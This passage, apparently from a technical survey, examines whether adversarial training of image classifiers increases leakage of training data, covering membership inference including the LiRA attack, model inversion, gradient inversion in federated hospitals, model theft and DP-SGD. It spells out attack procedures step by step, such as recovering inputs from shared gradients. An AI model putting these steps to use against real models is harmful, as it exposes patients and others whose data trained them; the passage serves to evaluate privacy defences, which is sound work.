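| Ordinary | 55.85% | 57.12% | 57.43% |
| PGD | 68.83% | 64.49% | 75.67% |
| Distributional | 64.07% | 59.49% | 67.16% |
| TRADES | 65.59% | 58.83% | 67.08% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised the attacker's advantage from 14.86% to 51.34%, a factor of 3.5. Among empirical defences, the largest increase was a factor of 3.2 on Yale Face and 2 on Fashion-MNIST. PGD training also roughly doubled the advantage on a data set of smartphone motion readings, so the effect extends beyond images.

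Compared with submitting only the original images, using the altered copy raised the attacker's accuracy from 61.69% to 68.83% against the PGD-trained face model, but only from 74.89% to 75.67% on CIFAR-10. A more elaborate attack, which pushed each image towards all nine wrong classes in turn, was right 69% of the time for the best-protected CIFAR-10 class and 91% for the least protected.

The other three defences were certified, so the attacker can also use the lowest confidence that the certification method proves possible within the budget. On Yale Face, the best attack was right between 64.48% and 76.05% of the time, depending on the defence. The top figure is an advantage of 52.10%, about 4.5 times that for the ordinary face model. This factor of 4.5 is the maximum over all six defences and comes from a certified one on the smallest data set, though people often quote it for adversarial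 training in general.

On Fashion-MNIST, the certified defences lowered the attack's accuracy to between 50.6% and 52.7%, below the 57.12% for ordinary training. These models fitted their training images poorly, classifying fewer than 90% of them correctly, so there was little for an attacker to detect. The methods could not handle the large network used for CIFAR-10, so Song and colleagues tested one on a small network and a fifth of the images. The attack's accuracy rose from 71.5% with ordinary training to 78.5% at a budget of 0.75/255. It fell back to 72.7% at 1.5/255, where the network fitted its training images less closely.

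The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still describes leakage as rising with robustness for both empirical and certified defences. This is too broad for certified defences, where leakage rose with robustness only when the model fitted its training set closely.

### Why robustness can reveal membership

Adversarial training makes a model's answers stable around its training images, but much of this stability does not extend to other images. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model in the study had a robust accuracy of 96% on its training images and 47% on test images. An attacker needs little more than this gap. Guessing "member" whenever the model still classifies the attacked copy of an image correctly is right for 96% of members and 53% of non-members, or about 75% overall. The ordinary model classifies 100% of clean training images and 95% of clean test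 images correctly, so the same rule applied to its answers on clean images is right only 52.5% of the time.

Individual records also affect a robust model more. Song and colleagues removed ten training images, one per class, retrained the model, and measured how much its confidence on the missing images changed. They did this six times, for 60 images in all. The changes were larger for the robust model than for the ordinary one. Differential privacy limits this dependence on a single record.

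Another experiment varied the share of training images that were attacked. Membership inference was right 57% of the time when none of the images were attacked, 67% when half were, 72% when three-quarters were and 76% when all were. Membership inference accuracy also rose with the perturbation budget used in training, from 66.5% at 2/255 to 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. Larger networks, which adversarial training needs to work well, also leaked more because they could fit the attacked training images better.

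In all these experiments, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images grew along with the leakage, so the results cannot show that robustness itself causes the leakage. Song and colleagues leave open whether robustness and privacy fundamentally conflict, and note that a method whose robustness generalised well might avoid the problem.

### When the trade-off arises in theory

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, worked out a case in which adversarial training can either raise or lower the risk. Each of d input values follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The model is a linear classifier whose weights cannot exceed γ. Hayes measures leakage by the loss gap, the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on the n training examples. With C = dγσ√(2/πn),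 the gaps are

ordinary training: C · e^(−nμ²/2σ²)

adversarial training: C · [e^(−n(r+μ)²/2σ²) + e^(−n(r−μ)²/2σ²) − e^(−nμ²/2σ²)].

Both gaps approach zero as the training set grows. But when the budget r is smaller than μ, the middle term of the second formula shrinks slowly, because r − μ is closer to zero than μ is. With μ = σ = 1, r = 0.5 and ten training examples, the gap after adversarial training is about 40 times the gap after ordinary training.

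Adversarial training leaks more in this range whenever

n > (σ² / 2μr) · log((μ + r)/(μ − r)).

With the same values, the threshold is about 1.1, so two examples are enough. If the data are ten times as noisy (σ = 10), the threshold rises to about 110. With fewer examples than the threshold, the robust model leaks slightly less.

The result reverses when r = 2μ. The middle term then equals the last one and cancels it, which leaves C · e^(−9nμ²/2σ²), smaller than the ordinary gap for every n. But 2μ is the distance between the centres of the two classes. An attacker with that budget can turn a typical example of one class into a typical example of the other, so this is a poor model of changes that a radiologist would overlook. Hayes accepts that "adversarial example" is the wrong term for such inputs.

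Small training sets are the more realistic exception. Hayes trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 subsets of various sizes. With 200 to 500 images, at most 1% of the full training set, the robust models resisted the attack better than ordinary ones, even at the usual budget of 8/255. As the subsets grew, membership inference became less accurate against both kinds of model, but its accuracy fell more slowly against the robust ones. This matches the theory for small budgets.

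The theory assumes that one threshold suits every record, so it measures only the average difference between members and non-members. Hayes checked this assumption and found that separate thresholds improved the attack's overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. However, overall accuracy is a poor measure of who is exposed.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, so it exposes some people completely. The other is right 50.05% of the time for each person, which makes it practically useless.

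They then tested the simple loss-threshold attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, where it was 60% accurate. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be training data, only 48% were in the training set. Of the 1% with the highest loss, none were. The attack is therefore good at showing that someone's data was *not* used, but patients usually worry about an attack showing that theirs was.

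Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing a low false positive rate (the share of non-members that the attack wrongly calls members) and reporting the true positive rate (the share of members it finds). At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss threshold attack found 0% of members. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) reports a similar near-chance result on CIFAR-10.

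Their own likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, judges each record against its own history:

1. Train many shadow models on random parts of a similar data set, so that about half of them include the record.
2. For each shadow model, convert its confidence p in the correct label to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 1.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that included the record, and another to the scores from those that did not.
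4. Compute the target model's score and divide its likelihood under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second. A high ratio suggests membership.

Suppose an ordinary-looking X-ray typically scores 5 when it is in the training set and 4.8 when it is not, with a standard deviation of 1. A target score of 5, or 99% confidence, gives a ratio of about 1.02, which is almost no evidence of membership. An unusual X-ray might typically score 3 as a member and −2 otherwise. A target score of 2 is only 88% confidence, but the ratio is about 1,800. A single loss threshold would wrongly rank the first image as more likely to be a member.

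### Robust models under LiRA

*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied this standard to adversarially trained models. It first showed why the standard matters by comparing two attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-100 model. Their average accuracy differed modestly, at 75.6% for a confidence threshold and 80.3% for LiRA, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold found 0.08% of members and LiRA found 25.7%. The threshold was worst at finding memorised records, meaning those the model would probably get wrong if they were left out of training.

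For each training method, they trained 128 models on about 30,000 images each and attacked ten of them. Two of the methods use adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also alters the model's weights during training, to make the trained model less sensitive to small weight changes. The clean gap in the table is clean accuracy on training images minus clean accuracy on new images, in percentage points.

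| Data | Training | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Clean gap | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 7.2 | 8.2% |
| | PGD | 38.8% | 17.0 | 23.8% |
| | TRADES | 45.2% | 16.2 | 17.9% |
| | PGD with AWP | 45.9% | 10.6 | 10.6% |
| | TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 11.4 | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 29.7 | 34.2% |
| | PGD | 16.9% | 48.2 | 68.6% |
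| | TRADES | 19.7% | 49.0 | 60.2% |
| | PGD with AWP | 23.9% | 30.9 | 39.9% |
| | TRADES with AWP | 23.3% | 44.6 | 57.5% |

The stronger attack confirms the main finding of Song and colleagues. PGD training nearly tripled the share of members found on CIFAR-10 and doubled it on CIFAR-100. It also doubled the share on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, from 5.3% to 10.6%.

PGD with AWP, however, was more robust than plain PGD on both CIFAR data sets and exposed far fewer members. Its figure of 10.6% on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across models, so it may not differ from the 8.2% for ordinary training. Li and colleagues conclude that greater robustness among adversarially trained models need not reduce privacy.

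They also argue that leakage depends less on the generalisation gap than earlier work suggested. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.71 with a confidence-based attack but only 0.22 with LiRA. But these correlations come from models trained with different kinds of data augmentation, such as cropping or blending images, and do not include the adversarially trained models. Among the adversarially trained models in the table, the gap still predicts leakage well. Ranking the five models by gap gives the same order as ranking them by leakage on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 only PGD and TRADES swap places.

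Adversarial training also changes whose records are exposed. Li and colleagues compared LiRA's two distributions for individual images. An unusual picture of a camel was already easy to identify as a member under ordinary training, and adversarial training made little difference. For a more typical picture of a raccoon, the two distributions overlapped under ordinary training but moved apart under adversarial training. A patient with an unremarkable X-ray might therefore lose more privacy from adversarial training than one with a distinctive X-ray.

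### Does LiRA overstate the danger?

In March 2026, Jebreel, Sánchez and their co-authors argued in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that most tests of LiRA overstate how well it works. Their first objection is that researchers test it on models that are overconfident about their training data. They retrained the standard CIFAR-10 model with more data augmentation, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and a stronger penalty on large weights. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of training examples that LiRA identified fell from 10.27% to 2.72%. When they started from a model already trained on ImageNet, it fell to 0.52%. Test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the first set of changes and to 97.0% with the ImageNet model.

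The best predictor of LiRA's success was the loss ratio, the average loss on test images divided by the average loss on training images. This ratio was 71 for the standard model and 1.88 after the extra regularisation. Across 41 configurations, models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable.

Their second objection is that researchers usually set the threshold using the target model's own training data, which a real attacker does not have. Researchers also test on equal numbers of members and non-members, although members are usually rare among the people an attacker might test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are members and the false positive rate is 0.1%. Against the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model of Li and colleagues, LiRA would correctly identify about 24 members and wrongly flag about 10 non-members, so 71% of the candidates it flagged would be members. Against the ordinary model,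 it would identify 8 members and again flag about 10 non-members, so only 45% would be members.

The third objection is that the results are hard to reproduce. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole procedure 12 times with different random seeds and an extremely low false positive rate. Only 7.6% of the records that LiRA flagged in any run were flagged in all of them, though the ranking of records by risk was much more stable. They point out that this variation between runs means a single run cannot reliably identify the patients most at risk, but it does not make any particular released model safe.

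None of the ten benchmark models in the study's main comparison was adversarially trained, and the study's central argument probably does not apply to models that are. LiRA weakened because the models stopped being overconfident about their training data, whereas standard PGD training encourages that overconfidence. The PGD models of Li and colleagues classified 99.2% of their CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 82.2% of new ones, so their loss ratio was probably well above 2. Jebreel and Sánchez list conditions in which LiRA may still work, including severe overfitting, scarce data and access to a model's internals, which a hostile hospital in a federation has.

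The objection about thresholds may not matter much either. For the overconfident CIFAR-10 model, the attack found 10.25% of members when the threshold was set from shadow models, instead of 10.27%. Realistic thresholds became unreliable only for the well-regularised models. The low share of members in the population, however, weakens an attack on any model.

Robust models are slightly better protected because attacking them takes more computation. Jebreel and Sánchez took about 29 hours to train 256 ordinary shadow models for CIFAR-10. If the target was trained with ten-step PGD, accurate shadow models need the same training, which takes up to 11 times as many gradient passes. That would take about two weeks on the same equipment, which might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded one.

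### Early stopping and more data

Early stopping is the standard remedy for robust overfitting. It should also make it harder to tell whose data a model was trained on, because it ends training before robust accuracy on the training images rises far above robust accuracy on the test images. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because Li and colleagues trained all their models for a fixed 100 epochs, and the CIFAR-10 model that Song and colleagues attacked had reached 96% robust accuracy on its training images.

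Results for ordinary models suggest that early stopping is not enough to protect privacy. Jebreel and Sánchez stopped training their standard CIFAR-10 model after 20 epochs without improvement on held-out images, and its loss ratio was still 71. Robust accuracy tends to peak early, so a rule based on it would usually stop training earlier and may protect privacy better.

More training data reduces leakage in both Hayes's theory and his experiments, but more slowly for robust models. A hospital network training a robust model would therefore need to add more patients' data to get the same reduction, and those patients could also become targets. Synthetic images avoid this problem only if the image generator does not reveal whose data it was trained on.

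### Regularisation

Song and colleagues tested a form of regularisation that pushes the model to produce similar outputs, on average, for clean and adversarial images. On Yale Face, it raised robust accuracy on test images from 77.6% to 88.5% and lowered the membership inference attack's accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%. The attacker's advantage was still more than twice as large as against the ordinary face model. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 51.5%, close to guessing. Robust accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.0%.

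These results are the best evidence that robustness and membership privacy can improve together, and the AWP results support this conclusion under a stronger attack. With PGD training, AWP cut the share of members found by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by about two-fifths on CIFAR-100, without reducing clean accuracy.

It is less clear whether the ordinary regularisation that weakened LiRA in 2026 would weaken it as much against robust models. Rice and colleagues found that similar techniques did no better than early stopping at preserving robust accuracy. They did not measure privacy, but if a technique doesn't close the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data, an attacker can probably still exploit that gap.

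Song and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This makes the model look less confident without changing its predicted labels, and it lowered the accuracy of their attacks. But an attacker who sees all the probabilities and knows the constant can undo the scaling, so it is weak protection.

### DeMem

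Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, add a penalty aimed at memorised records. Computing how strongly a model memorises each record would mean retraining it without that record, which is far too slow. They use the record's loss instead, because hard, unusual images tend to have both a high loss and a high memorisation score. The rank correlation between the two on CIFAR-100 was 0.50 for training images and 0.78 for test images. For each batch, the trainer minimises

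average loss + λ · variance of the losses within the batch,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Records with unusually high losses contribute most to the variance.

| Data | Training | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 20.3% → 12.4% | 36.0% → 35.0% |
| | TRADES | 12.1% → 8.5% | 44.4% → 42.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 67.2% → 64.7% | 15.8% → 15.6% |
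| | TRADES | 52.6% → 47.8% | 18.9% → 16.8% |

DeMem reduced leakage by about two-fifths for PGD training on CIFAR-10 and lowered both clean and robust accuracy by roughly one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, where the risk was much greater, it hardly helped, and LiRA still identified nearly two-thirds of the members. In tests by Li and colleagues, AWP did better on both data sets and also raised robust accuracy. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it makes DeMem hard to recommend as the first choice.

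Figures of this kind may also be unreliable. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-tested five other empirical privacy defences, adapting LiRA to each one and measuring its success only on planted records that resemble the most vulnerable ones. It found about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation suggested. An average over the data set can hide even a complete failure to protect one person. For example, a "defence" that revealed whether one particular person was in a set of 50,000 records would raise the true positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points.

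None of the five defences protected privacy as well as a carefully tuned version of DP-SGD with similar accuracy, even though that version added too little noise for a meaningful guarantee. Luo and Li compared DeMem with DP-SGD, but their DP-SGD model classified only 39% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 80% for DeMem, so the comparison shows little about how a well-tuned version would perform. They also averaged LiRA's success over all records. A more demanding test of DeMem or AWP would plant mislabelled images in the training set, much as Jung and Szyller did to audit robustness, and count how many LiRA finds.

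## Does it protect against reconstruction and other attacks on training data?

Adversarial training does not protect against attackers who reconstruct training data, and it may make one such attack, model inversion, easier. The evidence is less consistent than for membership inference, because researchers disagree about how to judge whether a reconstruction resembles the original. There is little evidence about attacks on sensitive attributes, on properties of the whole data set or on the model itself.

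### How model inversion works

In model inversion, the attacker picks a class and searches for an image that gets a high score for it. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, used a simple white-box version:

1. Start with a plain grey image.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to every pixel.
3. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score.
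4. Cut off any value below 0 or above 255, and repeat from step 2.

If s_c is the score for class c and α the step size, each round computes

x_new = clip(x + α · ∇ₓ s_c(x)).

This is almost the same as PGD, but the attacker does not have to stay close to a real image.

The reconstruction shows what the model associates with the class. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a good reconstruction shows the face of someone in the training data. A pneumonia class contains thousands of patients, and a typical pneumonia X-ray doesn't identify any of them. The privacy risk would be greater if a class held only a few patients, as with a rare disease.

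Against an ordinary network, this search for a high-scoring image usually produces noise. Suppose the score for "bird" depends on one visible clue, such as a beak, with a weight of 2, and on 1,000 faint clues with a weight of 0.1 each. Raising every clue by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score through the beak and 10 through the faint clues. The attacker soon has an image with a very high score and no recognisable bird. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore faint clues that an attacker can easily reverse, so the attacker can then raise the score only by drawing a beak.

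### The first direct test

Mejia and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks, two with ordinary training and one with adversarial training against changes of up to 10 levels per pixel. To produce a bird, they altered a grey image step by step until the network classified it as one. This took 3 steps on the ordinary wide network and 1,136 on the adversarially trained network of the same design, but the adversarially trained network's image looked like a bird. Images from the ordinary networks consisted mostly of sharp edges and repeated patterns.

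The scores fit the explanation above. The ordinary network gave its own noisy "bird" a score of 150, the robust network's clear bird 21, and training images an average of 11. The clear picture was therefore a good answer for the ordinary network too, but the attacker's search found noise with a much higher score first.

Mejia and colleagues also tried two more elaborate attacks. One builds the image at low resolution before adding detail, which keeps the search away from fine noise. This improved the results for the ordinary networks but hardly changed those for the robust one. The other uses an image generator to keep the images realistic. Neither attack extracted as much from an ordinary network as the simple attack did from the robust one.

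This is suggestive evidence from a single robust model. The average distance to the nearest training image was 82.4 for the robust network and 97.1 for an ordinary network of the same design, but the choice of nearest image depended partly on the target network. The robust network also fitted its training set more closely, with 99.7% accuracy against 95.7%, which may have contributed to the smaller distance. Mejia and colleagues could not distinguish copies of particular training images from general features of a class.

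### Does memorisation cause the leak?

Newer attacks search only among realistic images. The attacker takes a generator G, which turns a list of numbers z into a face, and looks for the z that minimises L(f(G(z)), c), the target model's loss for person c. The generator was trained on photographs of other people, so it provides the general structure of a face, and the information about person c comes from the target model.

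Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, used such attacks on face-recognition models. Most of their results come from the Plug-and-Play Attack, which tries many starting points, improves the promising ones for 50 steps and keeps the most stable results. A separate classifier then identifies the person in each reconstruction. It was right 88.2% of the time when the attack targeted an undefended ResNet-152 trained on 530 celebrities from the FaceScrub collection.

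Many defence designers assume that a model leaks because it stores too much information about its training images. Torp and colleagues tested this assumption in three ways, first by measuring HSIC, a statistic for how strongly a network's internal signals depend on the input images. A defence called BiDO penalises HSIC, but its standard form did not reduce it. With different settings, HSIC in the first block of layers fell from about 74 to 2, but the attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 78.0% against standard BiDO.

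Next, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could learn them only by rote. It memorised 99.6% of them and got almost every new image wrong. The attack failed on this network. The distance between reconstructions and real faces, as measured by a face-recognition network, was 1.25, compared with 0.77 for the normally trained model. This is not very surprising, because the attack looks for one face per class, and after shuffling each class was a mix of different people. The experiment shows that memorising individual images is not enough to make this particular attack work, but other attacks might still recover them.

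In the third experiment, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every image before training, always in the same positions, leaving about 1,100 of 50,176. The trained model was 91.0% accurate, and the attack succeeded 59.2% of the time. The attack succeeded only slightly more often, 63.4% of the time, against an undefended model that was trained on whole images and stopped early at a similar accuracy. The generator could fill in the missing parts because it had learned what faces look like. Under some theoretical privacy limits, the deleted pixels would count as perfectly protected, but those limits assume an attacker without such outside knowledge.

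### Privacy gained and robustness lost

Torp and colleagues propose a different cause: an attacker can reconstruct less from a model that relies more on non-robust features. Ordinary models rely partly on these patterns, which help to classify new images but which people cannot see and a tiny change can reverse. If they are right, defences against inversion should make models easier to fool.

They checked three defences. BiDO penalises HSIC, MID restricts how much information passes through a late layer, and TL-DMI starts from a publicly trained network and trains only its later layers on the private images. The results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub are typical:

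| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at r = 0.0005 | Reconstruction success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 84.7% | 78.0% |
| MID | 95.0% | 77.0% | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Across 18 models, a formula based on clean accuracy and on robust accuracy at three budgets predicted reconstruction success with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit) and an average error of about four percentage points. Clean accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction. Each point of reduced leakage was associated with a loss of 0.3 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the budget, though the largest estimate was very uncertain.

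The fit is impressive, but a formula with five coefficients can follow 18 data points fairly closely even when the underlying relationship is looser. With IF-GMI, a stronger attack, the R² was 0.84. The perturbation budgets were also tiny. Almost every model had a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255, so Torp and colleagues used budgets of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001, all less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The defences therefore reduced stability against minute changes, in models that had little or no robustness in the usual sense.

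The relationship did not hold for another group of defences, which obstruct the gradients the attacker follows. NegLS, for example, which trains a model to be extremely overconfident, cut reconstruction success to 16.0% while robust accuracy at 0.0005 stayed at 76.9%.

### Reversing adversarial training

A correlation cannot show that non-robust features cause the privacy gain, so Torp and colleagues built a training method that deliberately increases a model's reliance on them. For each image x with label y, the trainer picks a random wrong label y′ and uses PGD to find a tiny change that pushes the model towards y′. The model then learns to answer y′ for the altered image, and still learns y for the clean one:

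minimise over θ the average of [ L(f_θ(x), y) + λ · min over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(f_θ(x + δ), y′) ].

Ordinary adversarial training would teach the model to answer y in both cases. Here, the model instead learns to respond to the tiny change and ignore the visible face.

The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub and chose at random which five would get the extra term. The term cut reconstruction success from 84% to 6.5%. In the main comparison, clean accuracy with the term was 93.9%, about two points below the undefended model, but robust accuracy at 0.0005 fell to zero. Random assignment makes this experiment the best evidence that a change in training can cause the effect.

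These experiments included no attacks on adversarially trained models, so they do not show that ordinary adversarial training has the opposite effect. Torp and colleagues only infer that robust models may be inherently more exposed, and cite Mejia and colleagues in support. The undefended models already leaked more than four in five faces, so the figure had little room to rise.

### Direct attacks on robust face models

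In a follow-up, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) first tested their published formula on 32 models not used to fit it. The R² fell from 0.95 to 0.32. Adversarially trained models leaked far less than the formula predicted.

Smith and colleagues suspected that the standard attack was too weak, so they replaced its loss function and made its initial steps ten times as large. On FaceScrub, the attack's success rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against NegLS, and from 40.1% to 87.3% against Trap-MID, a defence that misdirects the attack towards planted patterns. It stayed low, at 5.8%, only against the model with reversed adversarial training. NegLS and Trap-MID had mostly hidden the leak from the standard attack, much as gradient masking hides adversarial examples.

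The classifier that scores the reconstructions may itself rely on invisible features, so they also had a second, adversarially trained classifier score the same images. The table shows the results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, using the strongest of three attacks for each measure. A smaller distance means a closer match to the real face.

| Target model | Success, ordinary scorer | Success, robust scorer | Distance |
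|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.9% | 76.4% | 0.71 |
| Adversarially trained, r = 0.01 | 84.2% | 97.0% | 0.76 |
| Adversarially trained, r = 0.031 | 63.2% | 96.0% | 0.83 |

Adversarial training reduced the leak according to the ordinary scorer and the distance measure, but increased it according to the robust scorer. A second network design and the IF-GMI attack gave the same split. On CelebA, another collection of celebrity faces, the robust scorer showed a smaller increase, from 66.2% for the undefended model to 71.3% and 73.4% for the two robust ones. On the same dataset, the distance measure showed that the mildly robust model leaked slightly more than the undefended one, while the more robust model leaked less.

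The robust scorer relies more on visible features, so its scores may be closer to a person's judgement. But it was trained with PGD, like the robust target models, and may recognise their reconstructions partly because it shares their features. Smith and colleagues treat neither scorer as correct. Asking people to match the reconstructions to photographs would be a more direct test. Until someone does this, the claim that adversarial training makes faces easier to reconstruct is plausible but unproven.

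A formula refitted to results from the stronger attacks and the robust scorer predicted leakage from the held-out models with an R² of 0.74 and a typical error of 16 percentage points. Its coefficients give about 98% for the most robust FaceScrub model above, close to the measured 96%. The same kind of formula, fitted to the standard attack and scorer, predicts 96% for this model, which leaked only 43% by that measure. Both predictions extrapolate far beyond the models used for fitting, because none of those had a robust accuracy above 29% at a budget of 0.0025, while this one had 85%.

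### Why meaningful gradients might help an attacker

A generator can produce only certain images, so the attacker can use only the part of the gradient that corresponds to a change the generator can make. Smith and colleagues measured this part with an alignment score,

‖P∇ₓL‖ / ‖∇ₓL‖,

where P removes every direction that the generator cannot follow. A score of 1 would mean that the attacker can use the whole gradient. The undefended FaceScrub model scored 0.14 and the two adversarially trained ones 0.42 and 0.39. Plots of the robust models' gradients trace the eyes, nose and mouth of the face.

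Alignment predicted leakage poorly, with an R² of only 0.09 on held-out models, although it suggests how robust training could help an attacker. Trap-MID had an alignment score of 0.01, yet the stronger attack still recovered 87% of its faces. The score describes the gradients along one search path, and an attacker using a different loss function can follow a better one.

### Visible features and memorised records

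Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain why a defence against one attack changes a model's exposure to others. Torp and colleagues reject memorisation as the cause of reconstruction. The two views mostly concern different attacks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Membership inference depends on how a single record affects a model. Modern model inversion tries to recover what the images of a class have in common, which a model can learn without memorising any of them.

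Inversion failed against the network with shuffled labels, but membership inference would succeed almost completely if the attacker knew those labels. An attacker who guessed "member" when the network's answer matched an image's shuffled label, and "non-member" otherwise, would be right for 99.6% of the training images and about 99.9% of new ones.

Adversarial training could worsen both kinds of leak, for separate reasons. It makes a model rely on visible features, which could make inversion easier. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger perturbation budget also makes the model more sensitive to whether an image was in the training set, because the ball of perturbed images around it is harder to fit. A remedy for memorisation, such as better regularisation, might therefore leave inversion just as easy.

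### Gradients shared in federated learning

Hospitals in a federation face a more direct threat, because their updates can reveal individual images. A single artificial neuron, for example, multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. The gradient for each weight equals the gradient for the constant times the corresponding input value, so the server operator can recover the input by division. If a hospital sends gradients of −0.5 for the constant and (−0.15, −0.10, −0.20) for the weights, dividing each weight gradient by −0.5 gives the exact input, (0.3, 0.2, 0.4).

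This simple division no longer works when a batch contains several images, because their gradients add up. In deeper networks, the attacker usually searches for images that would produce the same gradient, as in the hospital simulation by Ziegler and colleagues. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) compared the direction of the gradients but not their size, and recovered detailed images even from trained deep networks. Averaging over several images or training steps did not prevent the attack.

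Real federations can be harder targets than these experiments suggest. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals using statistics of the training data. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues showed that earlier attacks were impractical when clients updated these statistics during training, then designed one that worked. Attacks have kept improving, and *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes ways to calculate training images, singly or in small batches, directly from the gradients of convolutional layers, the main component of many image classifiers.

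Adversarial training would not hide a patient's X-ray from such an attacker. The hospital computes its gradient on the attacked version of the image, so a perfect reconstruction would return that version. At a budget of 8/255, the patient's chest would look the same as in the original. Torp and colleagues leave to future research whether the smoother behaviour of a robust model makes the search easier or harder.

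### Sensitive attributes and properties of the data set

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and wants a missing value, such as whether a patient smokes. One method tries each possible value and checks which one makes the model behave most like it does on training records. Adversarial training might weaken this attack when switching the attribute changes the input by less than the perturbation budget, because the model learns to give similar answers to all inputs within that distance of a training example. It offers no such benefit for larger changes. This reasoning is based on the training objective, not on experiments.

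In distribution inference, an attacker can try to estimate the share of patients from some group by training models on data sets with different shares and checking which ones behave most like the target model. Adversarial training might make the differences in the models' behaviour larger or smaller.

The images that Mejia and colleagues reconstructed from the robust model often included the typical background of a class, such as sky behind planes and water around boats. Dogs appear in many settings in CIFAR-10, and their reconstructions had little more than a contrasting colour behind them. This is weak evidence that inverting a robust medical classifier might reveal something that most images of a class share, such as a label from one type of scanner, even if it revealed no individual patient.

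### Model theft

Limited evidence suggests that adversarial training makes models easier to steal. Torp and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Khaled, Nicolescu and De Magalhães, which found that attackers could often extract adversarially trained models more effectively than ordinary ones. If this holds widely, it also matters for privacy, because a thief with a good copy could run the strongest inversion attacks, which need a model's weights.

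Robustness might also make model theft harder to prove. Duddu and colleagues describe fingerprinting methods in which the owner collects adversarial examples that fool the original model and checks whether they also fool a suspected copy. After adversarial training, many small changes no longer fool the original, so the owner may need larger ones. A fingerprinting method tested on ordinary models may therefore not work as well on robust ones.

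## Can it be combined with differentially private training?

Adversarial training can run inside differentially private training without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as each record contributes only one bounded gradient per step. The combination lowers accuracy, both on clean images and under attack. The size of the drop depends partly on settings that don't affect privacy, and on whether the model was first pre-trained on public data.

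### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD became the standard method for neural networks after Abadi (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, showed that it could train them within a single-digit privacy budget. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, including each record with the same small probability.
2. Compute the gradient for each record separately.
3. If a gradient is longer than a clipping bound C, shorten it to length C without changing its direction.
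4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.

Written as a formula, with learning rate η, batch size B, noise level σ and gradient g_i for record i, the step is

θ_new = θ − (η/B) · [ Σ g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + σC · z ],

where z contains one independent draw from the standard normal distribution for each weight. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). For B, Abadi's version uses the expected batch size, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains. The actual size varies with the random draw and depends slightly on whether a given record is in the data set.

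The noise can be much larger than the sum of the clipped gradients. For a network with 400,000 weights, σ = 1.3 and C = 1, the noise vector has a length of about 1.3 × √400,000, or 820, while the sum of 256 clipped gradients has a length of at most 256. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels out, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions.

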